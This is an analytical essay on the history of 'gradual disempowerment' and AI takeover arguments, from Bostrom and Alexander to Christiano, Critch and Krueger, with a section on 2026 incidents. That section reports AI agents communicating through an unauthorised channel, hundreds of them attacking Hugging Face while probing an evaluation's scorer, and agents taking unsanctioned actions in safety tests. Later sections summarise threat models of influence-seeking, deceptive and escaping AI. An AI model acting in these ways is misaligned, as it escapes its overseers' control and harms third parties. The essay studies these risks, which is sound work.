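The correlations answer only half of Pinker's argument. They show that abilities tend to rise together, but not how a system could skip the slow experiments that new knowledge often requires. They also don't address his point about dominance, which concerns what an AI would want. The standard answer to that point is instrumental convergence. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, notes that doomers have long argued that a machine needs no malice to kill us. On their view, an AI might take control of resources simply because they help with whatever task it has.

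Alexander then accuses Pinker of a series of failed predictions. He writes that Pinker seems to have found it implausible, at each new generation of GPT, that AI would become more intelligent. Alexander dates the first such prediction to 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 Marcus observed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not correctly answer how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander expected larger models to get this right and says Pinker guessed they would not. GPT-4 could answer it correctly. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI still failed to infer that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

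An account from the time supports part of this. Aaronson (2022), in *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling*, recalls that Pinker and Marcus were among those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Being unimpressed does not amount to a forecast, and the 2023 remark is vaguer than Alexander makes it sound, since a model can learn to solve one puzzle without improving exponentially. But Pinker concedes the main point when he admits that he underestimated language models.

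That admission also matters for whether Pinker shifted the goalposts. He kept his conclusion after one of his reasons for it turned out to be wrong, but he openly admitted the error, and his argument about dominance doesn't depend on AI staying weak. Takeover theorists should be judged the same way when they admit they were surprised, as Rob Bensinger of MIRI did about GPT-4.

In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Rutger Bregman (2026) goes further than Alexander. Bregman used to agree with critics who called AI a con. He now says that the experts who sound reasonable have been wrong for over a decade, while another group that sounds insane keeps being right. He claims that events are five months ahead of the second group's scariest predictions.

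Bregman's verdict is almost the opposite of Mock's because the two are scoring different forecasts. Bregman's losing side includes people who said that AI would stop improving, such as the writer Ed Zitron. The people who warned about AI have clearly done better than Zitron on that question, but this does not show that they are right about takeover. Nor does it count against sceptics who never doubted what AI could do. One of them is Jerry Kaplan, a Stanford lecturer whom Yascha Mounk interviewed in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*. Kaplan has argued that we may already have something like AGI, yet he compares the risk of extinction through AI to the risk that aliens will land tomorrow.

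### The agent incidents

Events in 2026 gave more direct evidence about whether AI systems stay within the limits people set for them. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack. According to Singal, OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

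Other tests produced similar evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of its 122 runs in July. In September OpenAI shelved the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These events count against the view that language models simply do what people mean. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they coordinated in ways that OpenAI had not anticipated. They had no exotic goal, but instrumental convergence predicts roughly this behaviour even from a system with an ordinary task, which seeks access and information because they help with the task. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. That also fits Byrnes's forecast that models would become less trustworthy as developers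 relied more on rewarding results, although a single incident can't show a trend.

METR's judgement about the motive also limits what the break-in can prove. An agent that studies its scorer is trying to get a better score, and it has no obvious use for power once the test is over. No agent in these incidents is known to have sought power that would outlast its task. In 112 of the UK institute's 122 runs, agents took no unsanctioned action. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 (its published report on a model's testing) rated the risk from misalignment as low. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and its rating is little evidence about OpenAI's agents.

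Some sceptics think the break-in shows nothing about AI's intentions. A columnist for TechCentral.ie blames appalling information security and asks why there was no air gap (physical separation from outside networks). The columnist also says a language model cannot decide anything because it has no mind. Better security might well have stopped the agents, but poor security doesn't explain why hundreds of them joined an attack. A break-in also does a company the same harm whether or not the agents have minds.

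Mechanize could cite the episode as support for its view. Its founders expect AI to pass through a long middle stage in which people notice problems and fix them, and withholding a model that oversteps its authority looks like an example. But the victim noticed the attack before the developer did, which suggests that developers may miss subtler misbehaviour. The incidents are also weak evidence about superintelligence, for the same reason that friendly chatbots are.

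Claim 1 is therefore weaker than when Mock gave his verdict in March. Language models still understand loosely worded requests much better than the old stories suggested. But the prediction that AI systems would exceed their authority in pursuit of a goal has come true in a limited form. That prediction was never unique to the takeover literature, and the prediction that AI systems would seize power remains untested.

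### Louder warnings of sudden loss of control

Warnings of AI takeover grew louder in 2026, whereas one would expect them to fade if people had taken up gradual disempowerment because they had given up on takeover. In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that estimate "not unreasonable".

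Amodei then called for a coordinated slowdown because of the Hugging Face attack and the prospect of AI that improves itself without human help, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. The heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly agreed. METR's Chris Painter testified to the US Senate on 30 September about agent incidents, according to the list of links for Liron Shapira's podcast episode *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. One part of that episode is titled "The End of 'Alignment by Default'", a reference to the hope that ordinary training will produce well-behaved AI.

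These warnings rest on familiar parts of the takeover argument, especially rapid self-improvement. Prospect points out that they are "nothing new" and that Bostrom gave a similar warning in 2014. Fear of an AI catastrophe was still common among AI researchers when the new papers on gradual disempowerment began to appear. Noahpinion cites a 2024 survey of thousands of these researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 5–10% probability to human extinction or something comparably bad.

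Some people express both worries at once. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a later post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who warned that humanity might lose control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. In the same post he rejected a "handover" of society to AI and called for a future where all humans have more agency and empowerment. Writers on the gradual risk fear such a handover, and Wang evidently doesn't see that worry as a replacement for the fear of sudden loss of control.

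Some of the writers who warned of slow harms in 2026 were sceptical about extinction. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, argues that people who blindly believe warnings of extinction miss real risks, such as economic or societal destabilisation as AI changes how people work and communicate. The TechCentral.ie columnist lists lost jobs, wealth concentrated among the already rich and a decline in our ability to discern, and complains that no one really cares about them. Neither writer has a takeover forecast to defend, so their concern about slow harms is not a retreat from one. However, their worries only partly overlap with gradual disempowerment, because neither predicts a permanent loss of human control.

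A critic could still suspect a motte-and-bailey, in which people defended the modest claim of gradual disempowerment while language models looked friendly, then returned to the bolder claim of takeover once agents misbehaved. To show that, the critic would have to find writers who dropped the takeover forecast in 2024 or 2025 and took it up again after July 2026. The prominent voices of that September are poor candidates. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Amodei said openly that the last few months had convinced him of the need to slow down. The columnist at TechCentral.ie suspects a commercial motive, since regulation would keep new competitors out while the AI companies struggle to make money. That is a reason to discount what the companies' leaders say about the risk, but it isn't evidence that anyone abandoned the takeover forecast.

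The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has said that events like these changed his mind about the danger of AI. They can't be the whole explanation, because he had already written in an earlier essay, *delegation and destruction*, that learning more about AI's likely future had led him to "better appreciate the real dangers". He and Bregman both became more worried as they learned more about AI, whereas the charge of retreat is about people who were worried from the start and needed a new reason to stay worried.

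## Bostrom and Alexander on gradual loss of human control, 2002 to 2016

Nick Bostrom and Scott Alexander wrote several texts describing humans slowly losing control before 2018, when OpenAI released the first GPT model, and Kulveit and colleagues cite three of them as related work. These texts show that the idea is older than language models, although each lacks part of the later argument.

### Bostrom's whimpers

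In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted the ways humanity could lose its future into four groups. A bang is a sudden extinction. In a crunch, people survive but never reach a "posthuman" civilisation, meaning one far beyond ours in technology and ability. In a shriek, they reach that stage but realise only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, the slow case, a posthuman civilisation develops "gradually but irrevocably" towards losing nearly everything we value.

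His main example is evolution eroding human values. He sets out the reasoning in eleven steps in an appendix, calling it a suggestive narrative rather than a proof. Humans evolve slowly because they reproduce slowly. Machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly and redesign themselves as soon as they saw an advantage in it, so they would evolve much faster. The most productive activities may not be the ones we value. Anyone who uses resources for "hobbies", meaning anything less than fully productive, would then fall behind those who don't. A society could subsidise its hobbyists, but it would fall behind societies that put everything into growth. Bostrom concluded that stopping this process might require a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

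In this argument, competition can produce the result without anyone intending it. But Bostrom hardly describes how people would lose their influence, and he doesn't mention elections, employers or tax offices in the article's account of the whimper.

In 2002, Bostrom nevertheless gave the evolutionary whimper far more room than takeover by a misaligned AI. The whimper gets about 900 words, most of them in the appendix, while a badly programmed superintelligence gets about 110, in one paragraph among the bangs and one sentence among the shrieks. This comparison leaves out two related takeovers, one by an uploaded human mind and one by a small group in control of the first superintelligence. Length also doesn't measure how likely he thought each disaster was. He ranked the bangs roughly by probability and put the superintelligence fourth, whereas he thought a whimper might take a relatively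 long time. But he also called the evolutionary whimper "a weighty concern" for long-term strategy, because choices made soon might determine whether it could still be stopped.

### The evolutionary argument in full

The appendix summarised a companion paper that Bostrom was slow to finish. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, Wilson (2004) quotes Bostrom's remark that the half-written essay had been "lying around since 2001".

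In the finished version of *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues against the belief that evolution will keep producing better forms of life because it has done so until now. He lists sudden disasters, including AI with badly chosen goals, then supposes that none of them happens and asks what competition would do to us instead.

In his first scenario, people upload their minds from brains to computers and make many copies. Engineers learn to separate the modules of a mind, such as those for arithmetic or language, and connect them with modules from other minds. Modules that fit a common standard work together better and earn more. An upload can buy its arithmetic from a specialist, then its language, and then even the decisions about its personal life. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves, like people who enjoy knitting their own cardigans, are less efficient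 and are eventually outcompeted. There may be no niche left for minds like ours, and possibly nothing conscious will remain at all. In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers remain conscious, but competition leaves them only drudgery aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

He then explains why our present comforts might be temporary. Average incomes have risen because the economy grew faster than the population, and the population grew slowly because children take years to mature and many couples want few. Uploads could double their numbers within days, and if nobody restricted copying, average income would fall close to subsistence.

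One objection is that art, humour and play may survive because they are useful displays, like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. Bostrom replies that advanced minds may not reproduce sexually and that an auditing firm could certify their qualities using fewer resources. Some displays of this kind, such as gang violence, would also do nothing to make the future better.

The losers in this competition might not die out. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One increases its wealth by 5% a year, while the other spends a little on enjoyment and increases its wealth by 4%. After 500 years the second group is more than 300 million times richer than when it started, yet it owns less than 1% of the total. Bostrom would count this as a disaster too, because the faster group has taken resources that the other would have used for something worthwhile. Kulveit and colleagues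 later made a similar distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment.

Bostrom doubts that a free market would protect the slower group. He thinks the more productive types might rob the others openly or influence governments to pass laws in their favour. The second possibility anticipates the later argument about the state, but it is one clause in a 33-page essay, and Bostrom doesn't ask why governments looked after people in the first place. He doesn't consider the answer Duvenaud later gave, that states needed their citizens' work and military service. He also doesn't mention voting, and he discusses culture mainly as a possible source of pressure to have more children.

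The arguments differ more in what they count as the harm. Most of the competitors Bostrom describes are digital minds descended from humans, and he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. For him, the catastrophe is that consciousness or enjoyment disappears. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about living people losing their say over existing institutions, so someone could accept either worry and reject the other.

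### One chapter of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a passage taken largely from an essay he wrote in 2004. In the essay he imagined a very advanced society without any being whose welfare matters, and called it "uninhabited". The book rewords the description slightly and adds the image "A Disneyland with no children". In a post reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged, Alexander worried that love, art and hobbies are not the most economically productive things we could do. He felt that Bostrom had gone further by worrying about consciousness itself.

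The passage comes from a chapter on multipolar scenarios, in which many powerful AI systems exist and none controls the rest. This chapter is closer to the later argument than the 2004 essay is, because it covers humans no longer being needed as workers, as well as competition and an outcome that nobody chose. It opens by comparing human workers with horses, which lost most of their work to machines, and then discusses wages, capital and welfare.

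The multipolar chapter takes up 32 of about 320 pages, and the part about minds that outsource their functions, where the Disneyland appears, takes up about two. The five chapters that lead from the intelligence explosion to whether doom is the default outcome take up 80 pages, and two more on controlling a superintelligence take up 39. The multipolar chapter is about as long as the whole 2004 essay, so Bostrom gave the slow risk about as much space as before, but a smaller share of the whole work.

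Readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came away with the takeover argument. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, centres on the thesis that an intelligence explosion could plausibly end in human extinction. The online *Superintelligence reading group* gave seven weekly sessions to the takeover argument and three to the multipolar chapter. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom in The New Yorker, gives readers the image of humans as small children playing with a bomb, which is a poor picture of gradual loss of control.

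### Alexander on competition and automated companies

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), published in the same month as his post on the Disneyland, is about competition in general. Alexander used Moloch, an ancient god to whom people supposedly sacrificed children, as a name for what he called multipolar traps. *Rat King 1518*, an essay that summarises his, quotes the principle that in a competition to maximise one thing, someone sees a chance "to throw some other value under the bus". Those who take the chance prosper and the rest die out. Everyone ends up worse off, in about the same relative position as before.

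In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz counts fourteen scenarios in Alexander's essay. In one, fishermen would all gain if everyone used filters, but nobody can punish those who refuse, so they fail to cooperate. Others include arms races and governments cutting taxes to attract business. Alexander thinks the damage is limited for now, partly because companies have to please customers and politicians have to please voters. Technology could remove that limit. Once robots do everything better and more cheaply, people have nothing to offer as workers, and without wages they have little to offer as customers.

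Alexander's essay is the closest of the early texts to *Gradual Disempowerment*. He describes competition and redundant humans without a villain, and he recognises that voters restrain governments. But he says little about the state's dependence on its citizens for taxes and soldiers, which takes Duvenaud's version beyond markets. Alexander's remedy is also different. He hopes for a "Gardener", an entity devoted to human values and powerful enough to overrule competition, which would play much the same role as Bostrom's singleton.

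Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that the outlook is more hopeful if they are only 95% selfish. This answers the fishermen example well, since a few people willing to bear the cost of cooperating can sometimes keep a group together. It is weaker against Bostrom, because in his model a small minority that cares only about growth will multiply until it dominates, however kind everyone else is.

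Two years later Alexander applied the idea to companies in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on Slate Star Codex. He imagines a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families and its chief executive wants a yacht. The firm replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program that runs businesses. Each change raises profits. Then an automated investment fund buys the firm, which now makes batteries for lorries that carry raw materials to other automated firms. If this happened everywhere, the economy could go on building mines, railways and factories without serving anyone.

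Alexander then argues against part of his own scenario. Two companies could in theory keep each other going, one making mining robots from steel and the other using the robots to mine more steel, but he can't see why anyone would set up such a loop on purpose. People founded the first companies to sell things to people, and every chain of corporate owners should end with a human shareholder. Humans would lose their place as customers and owners only by accident, for example if a hundred layers of companies each served the one below slightly badly. He worries more about control, because companies already look for loopholes in regulations or take over the regulators, and automated companies would be better at it. He writes that people today can at least imagine that electing Bernie Sanders would fix the economy, and that under automated companies they would lose even that illusion.

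The post is more than 2,000 words long, and nearly all of it is about the slow scenario. Alexander describes elections as a restraint that would stop working, but he says almost nothing about culture, and he treats the state as a regulator rather than as something that depends on its citizens. In the last section he says he doesn't expect any of this to happen, because he thinks superintelligence will probably "explode while still in the lab", before anyone can build an economy around it.

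### Existence and prominence

The critic's best answer is that an early date proves only that somebody had the idea. *Superintelligence* was the best-known book on the subject, and it treated the slow risk as a side issue. After *Meditations on Moloch* appeared, a member of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford responded in *Moloch* that the idea was "very interesting" and that the institute "may try to do some research" on it, although Bostrom had published his own version twelve years earlier. A group that considered slow loss of control a central danger would be unlikely to respond so tentatively.

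Raemon (2022) later used the Disneyland passage, in which Bostrom describes a slow catastrophe, to introduce writing about a fast one. The passage is the epigraph to *Takeoff & Takeover*, a collection of LessWrong essays that includes a forecast of when AI will arrive and two essays about how it might take over.

I would not extend this answer to every text. *The Future of Human Evolution* is entirely about slow loss, and in 2002 Bostrom gave the whimper more space than misaligned AI. *Meditations on Moloch* takes 47 minutes to read, according to *Eldritch Analogies*, a LessWrong index page. Readers of Bostrom and Alexander knew the idea well, but it did not set the research agenda. Paul Christiano's 2019 post on slow failure brought it closer to the AI systems that researchers were building.

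Claim 2 is therefore wrong about when the argument originated. We can't tell from texts written by 2016 whether people later revived it because takeover had become harder to defend, but those texts do show that reviving it for that reason could be reasonable. Bostrom asked what would happen if no sudden disaster came first, and Alexander expected something like his automated economy if AI arrived without an intelligence explosion. Someone who accepted that reasoning and later came to doubt the explosion ought to worry more about the slow scenario, and this would be an ordinary change of mind as long as they admitted the doubt.

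It also means that the two risks are not strictly independent in these early versions, whereas proponents say they are in the later one. Evidence against a sudden explosion makes Alexander's automated economy more likely. Evidence that AI systems are easy to align also suggests that this economy would be less dangerous, because he thought controlling automated companies would come down to giving AI the right goals.

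## Christiano, Critch and Krueger on gradual failure, 2019 to 2021

Between 2019 and 2021 several researchers in AI safety and AI governance wrote their own accounts of slow failure. Bostrom had imagined competition among uploaded minds, and Alexander an economy of automated companies. The later researchers paid more attention to how engineers train AI systems and to the incentives of the firms and states that use them.

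These texts came out before the evidence that critics usually cite, which is that companies can train language models to cooperate and to follow instructions as users mean them. Barnett's argument about value identification, for example, relied on GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Nobody writing about slow failure in 2019 could have been retreating in response to that evidence. Language models did already exist, and some of these texts came out after GPT-3. OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in February 2019, GPT-3 in May 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022.

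### Christiano's whimper and bang

Paul Christiano (2019), who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published *What failure looks like* on 17 March, a month after the company announced GPT-2. He thinks failure probably won't look like the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He describes two alternatives, "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang", and adds that none of his concerns is new.

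The whimper depends on some goals being easier to measure than others. If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because you can't quickly test whether you have succeeded. Machine learning works by trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expects it to help much more with goals that are easy to measure. A police force could become very good at reducing reported crime without becoming equally good at preventing crime.

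He then imagines a society that leaves more and more decisions to such systems. Companies pursue profit as a measure of what they do for consumers, and eventually earn most of it by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors still own shares, but their advisers trick them into thinking their money is changing the world. The police hide their failures and suppress complaints. Legislation seems to help constituents while making it harder for them to see what is wrong. At first people notice these problems and choose better measures. Later this becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so AI systems take over the job, and they too pursue something easy to measure.

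Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like" (2019) describes a future in which there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really do get richer for a while, and educated observers disagree about whether the automated economy is any worse than one run by shareholders and corrupt officials. A state that slows automation falls behind economically and militarily. Eventually, humans lose any real ability to influence where their society is going.

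Christiano's account is close to the one that Kulveit's group published six years later. He covers companies, the police and the legislature, and nobody in his account has to plan the outcome. Institutions go on trying to serve people but aim at the wrong measures. Duvenaud expects states to neglect people because they will no longer need people's work, a reason Christiano does not give.

The bang concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out many policies (ways of deciding what to do) and keeps those that score well. Like the AI that wanted only digits of pi, a policy that wants influence would score well by doing what its developers reward. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such policies. One reason for worry is instrumental convergence, which means that influence is useful for many goals, while the goal the developers intended is only one of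 them. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so the system might acquire roughly the right goals before it is clever enough to fake them. He thinks it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

Such systems would at first make themselves useful and look harmless. Testing them for good behaviour would be risky because it rewards whatever passes the test. Some might fail early and visibly, like an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. Eventually society would depend on automation too heavily to recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then set off a cascade of failures, and influence-seeking systems would stop cooperating because they would gain more from controlling the aftermath. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which generals find that their automated army ignores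 an order.

In this report's terms, Christiano's "bang" is a takeover and his "whimper" is gradual disempowerment. He described both in one post and expected them to interact. In his account, the slow loss of control makes society dependent on systems it doesn't understand, and the bang is a rapid change from that situation to a much worse one. He saw no clear boundary between a system that pursues a bad measure and one that has stopped pursuing the measure.

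Christiano hadn't ruled out the classic takeover scenario. He wrote that if AI improved fast enough, his expectations would look more like the stereotype, with much the same problems arising inside one laboratory instead of across the world. His disagreement with the older writers was partly about speed, and he stated it openly well before there were friendly chatbots that the older predictions had to account for.

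The post gives less support to the proponents' claim that the gradual risk is independent of takeover. Christiano calls the whimper and the bang the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. Both depend on the same failure, so evidence that developers can solve intent alignment would make both less likely, though a chatbot's good behavior is weaker evidence about the bang. Tom Davidson later compared gradual disempowerment with Christiano's post when discussing what the gradual risk depends on.

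Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, interviewed Christiano that September as one of the researchers who were relatively hopeful about advanced AI. He was therefore not a committed pessimist who needed a reason to keep predicting doom. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, which already allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. If he knew that people would fail as badly as possible, he would expect to lose close to 100% of the future's value.

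### Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective

On 11 February 2019, a month before Christiano's post, two AI governance researchers gave a name to the kind of risk that comes from incentives. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts usually divided the dangers into misuse, such as faked videos for political disruption, and accidents, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes. They thought both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, when somebody misuses the technology or a system malfunctions, although the important causes often come much earlier.

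Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the railways before the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, European states had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped to start the war and widen it. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the risk would have fallen much if one person or machine had behaved differently. If it would have stayed about the same, they suggest looking at the structure, as someone studying an avalanche might ask why the slope was so steep rather than what set it off.

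AI can change the structure in which people act. If it helped one country find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second country might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the war that followed could be fought without any AI weapons. Structure can also affect AI. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person. Investigators showed that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit.

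The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, so the three labels overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) makes the same point and warns that a separate category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves describe a structural "perspective" that should complement the other two.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article is good evidence that people were discussing structural risk before ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that they were discussing gradual disempowerment. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write mostly about war, cyberattacks and safety regulation. They mention that AI could displace labour, in the same sentence as monopolies and the loss of privacy, but they don't suggest that humans might permanently lose control of their institutions. They also don't discuss superintelligence, so they had no takeover forecast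 to defend. They took their approach from social science, which has long studied how segregation or war can arise without anyone intending it.

### Critch and Krueger's displaced humans

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) connected economic displacement to human extinction. Andrew Critch worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Their report, dated 11 June 2020, appeared shortly after GPT-3 and examined 29 directions for technical research. They wrote that it wasn't meant to show that an AI catastrophe was likely. They also wrote that the AI systems in use at the time were too limited to pose an existential risk.

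Critch and Krueger call AI "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group agreed to try. They use this definition rather than starting from superintelligence because they think a system could threaten humanity without surpassing people at nearly everything. A virus can kill an animal by copying itself quickly without being more intelligent than the animal, and they think fast self-replication might likewise be enough to make AI prepotent. The ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, "suddenly or gradually", might also be enough.

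They then argue that prepotent AI would probably be fatal unless people took great care. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. A global change that ignored human needs could easily make the Earth uninhabitable for us, even if no AI had the goal of harming anyone.

Critch and Krueger describe several social conditions that could lead to this. One is the economic displacement of humans, which has the following stages:

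- AI systems gradually replace human workers until most trade and consumption involve no people. Critch and Krueger call this a bleak future, though not yet a threat to survival.
- Companies that run without people, perhaps set up by idealists who want more efficiency or transparency, outcompete human institutions.
- Some of these companies move into mining, oil drilling or forestry and supply raw materials to the others.
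- Together they sustain and expand an economy without humans, who then have nothing to offer in exchange for better treatment.

At that point the machine economy might be prepotent even though nobody had decided to build it. Its waste and resource use would endanger people by default. Human survival would depend on whether the leading companies protected the environment and provided something like social assistance for reasons other than people's economic output. Duvenaud later asked almost the same question about the state. Critch and Krueger also worry about "enfeeblement", in which people who rely on AI lose the physical and mental abilities they need to manage dangerous technology.

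The technical argument behind these examples is about delegation. Critch and Krueger write that most safety research had studied one person delegating tasks to one AI system. If engineers made that work for a powerful system, others would copy or buy it, and soon many people would be delegating tasks to many interacting systems. These systems might be unsafe together even if each one obeyed its owner. Critch and Krueger compare this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' automated trading programs contributed to a sudden fall in the US stock market.

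Displacement takes up only about a page of the report, which is more than 100 pages long. The report also describes familiar takeover risks, including a system that hides its abilities until someone deploys it and one that escapes because it has acquired deployment as a goal. Like Christiano, Critch and Krueger held both worries. Krueger later became a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. In 2020 he had already described humans losing their economic leverage, so he can't have taken up the idea because GPT-4 turned out to be friendly.

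The two texts do differ in what they count as the catastrophe. In 2020 Critch and Krueger considered only extinction, because it is relatively concrete and nearly everyone wants to avoid it. They set aside futures in which people survive but do badly. Losing economic influence mattered in their report because it could end in extinction. A critic could fairly call permanent disempowerment a weaker outcome than extinction, but the 2020 report already described the process that leads to disempowerment.

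### The production web

Critch turned that page into a full story on 31 March 2021, ten months after GPT-3. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells how a network of automated companies, which he calls the production web, gradually escapes human control:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology firms use it to build management assistants, which study a company's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work.
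2. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts the software.
3. Mostly automated companies negotiate faster, and they begin to trade with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities. With new factories whose robots can build almost anything, they can operate without outside suppliers. Another assistant learns to write software and improve the first one. Within a few years machines replace nearly all the human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
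4. Goods become very cheap. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail that would have shown them what the companies were doing.
5. Even company boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. It is hard to sue them, because antitrust law asks whether consumers are worse off and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods.
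6. People finally agree that the companies' aims don't include human survival. By then the facilities are well defended and everyone depends on them.
7. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, until humans can no longer live.

The production web story begins with software that handles language well and becomes useful to managers, so the usefulness of language models can't count against it as it might against a story about a rigidly literal AI. The story would be much less plausible, though, if companies that kept people in charge went on outcompeting automated ones, or if regulators could easily follow what automated companies did.

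Critch changes the details to show that they matter little. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich until the stricter countries give way. He calls the common element a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It may be easier to change the whole group's plan than to stop one member. Competition to produce more has a similar effect on companies, because any firm that stops automating loses business to those that continue.

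This argument doesn't require a gradual process. In Critch's fastest version, someone releases automated bargaining software on day 1, organisations run by it have deals with almost every major company by day 150, and in the second year they begin covering the Earth with factories. Critch objected to the habit of looking for a single culprit, and both his slow and fast stories lack one. Structural risk and gradual risk are therefore separate ideas, though they often occur together.

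Christiano questioned in the comments whether each machine in the production web does as it was told. He asked why shareholders would end up with nothing if their company's AI were loyal to them. A loyal AI chief executive, he argued, would explain the danger to its board and would work to secure food or oxygen if either ran short. He thought it was a standard case of misalignment for a system to keep its owners happy from day to day while drifting further from what they want, so he read the story as mostly about the problem he already worked on.

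Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. At first the program consults the board regularly. The board sees that this slows the company and tells the program to consult less. The program may warn that it will then serve the board less well, but the board tells it to carry on. Every board wants the others to stop, but they can't reach an agreement. The program follows its instructions throughout, and the company still ends up far from what its owners wanted. This is a coherent account of how obedient systems could produce a bad result, but it explains the early steps better than the last one, because it is hard to see why boards would keep approving such instructions once people had started to run out of oxygen.

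Carl Shulman, another participant, focused on that weakness. He argued that reasonably honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of the United States and China that their own deaths were approaching, and that those governments are strong enough to restrain companies and few enough to reach an agreement. He thought that making each AI faithful to its own user would remove most of the risk. Christiano added that protecting human interests costs very little, so companies that did it would fall behind extremely slowly. Bostrom's 2004 example supports him on the speed, since the slower group took 500 years to fall below 1% of total wealth. Critch answered that small advantages add up, and that each one may be too small to alarm a government.

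Critch also put at least a 10% chance on a race this century in which two or more cultures give up control over their AI until humanity dies out, and at most about 3% on a world takeover by a single AI power. He said both figures had fallen a good deal over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss harm and governments had begun to press for regulation. The fall in both is evidence that Critch was not retreating from takeover, as a critic might suspect because he had earlier been a research fellow at MIRI. Someone who replaces one fear with another should become more worried about the second as he gives up the first.

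Critch didn't present the idea as new, and he listed earlier work on processes of this kind, including Alexander's *Ascended Economy?*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article and his own report with Krueger. He complained that technical researchers had given such risks too little attention and that most of the interest came from the humanities and social sciences. One reviewer on LessWrong called the post one of the most important on the subject and made everyone they mentored study it, but objected that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time. Another thought that the biggest problems do concern AI agents and that the post distracted from them.

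### What researchers believed in 2020

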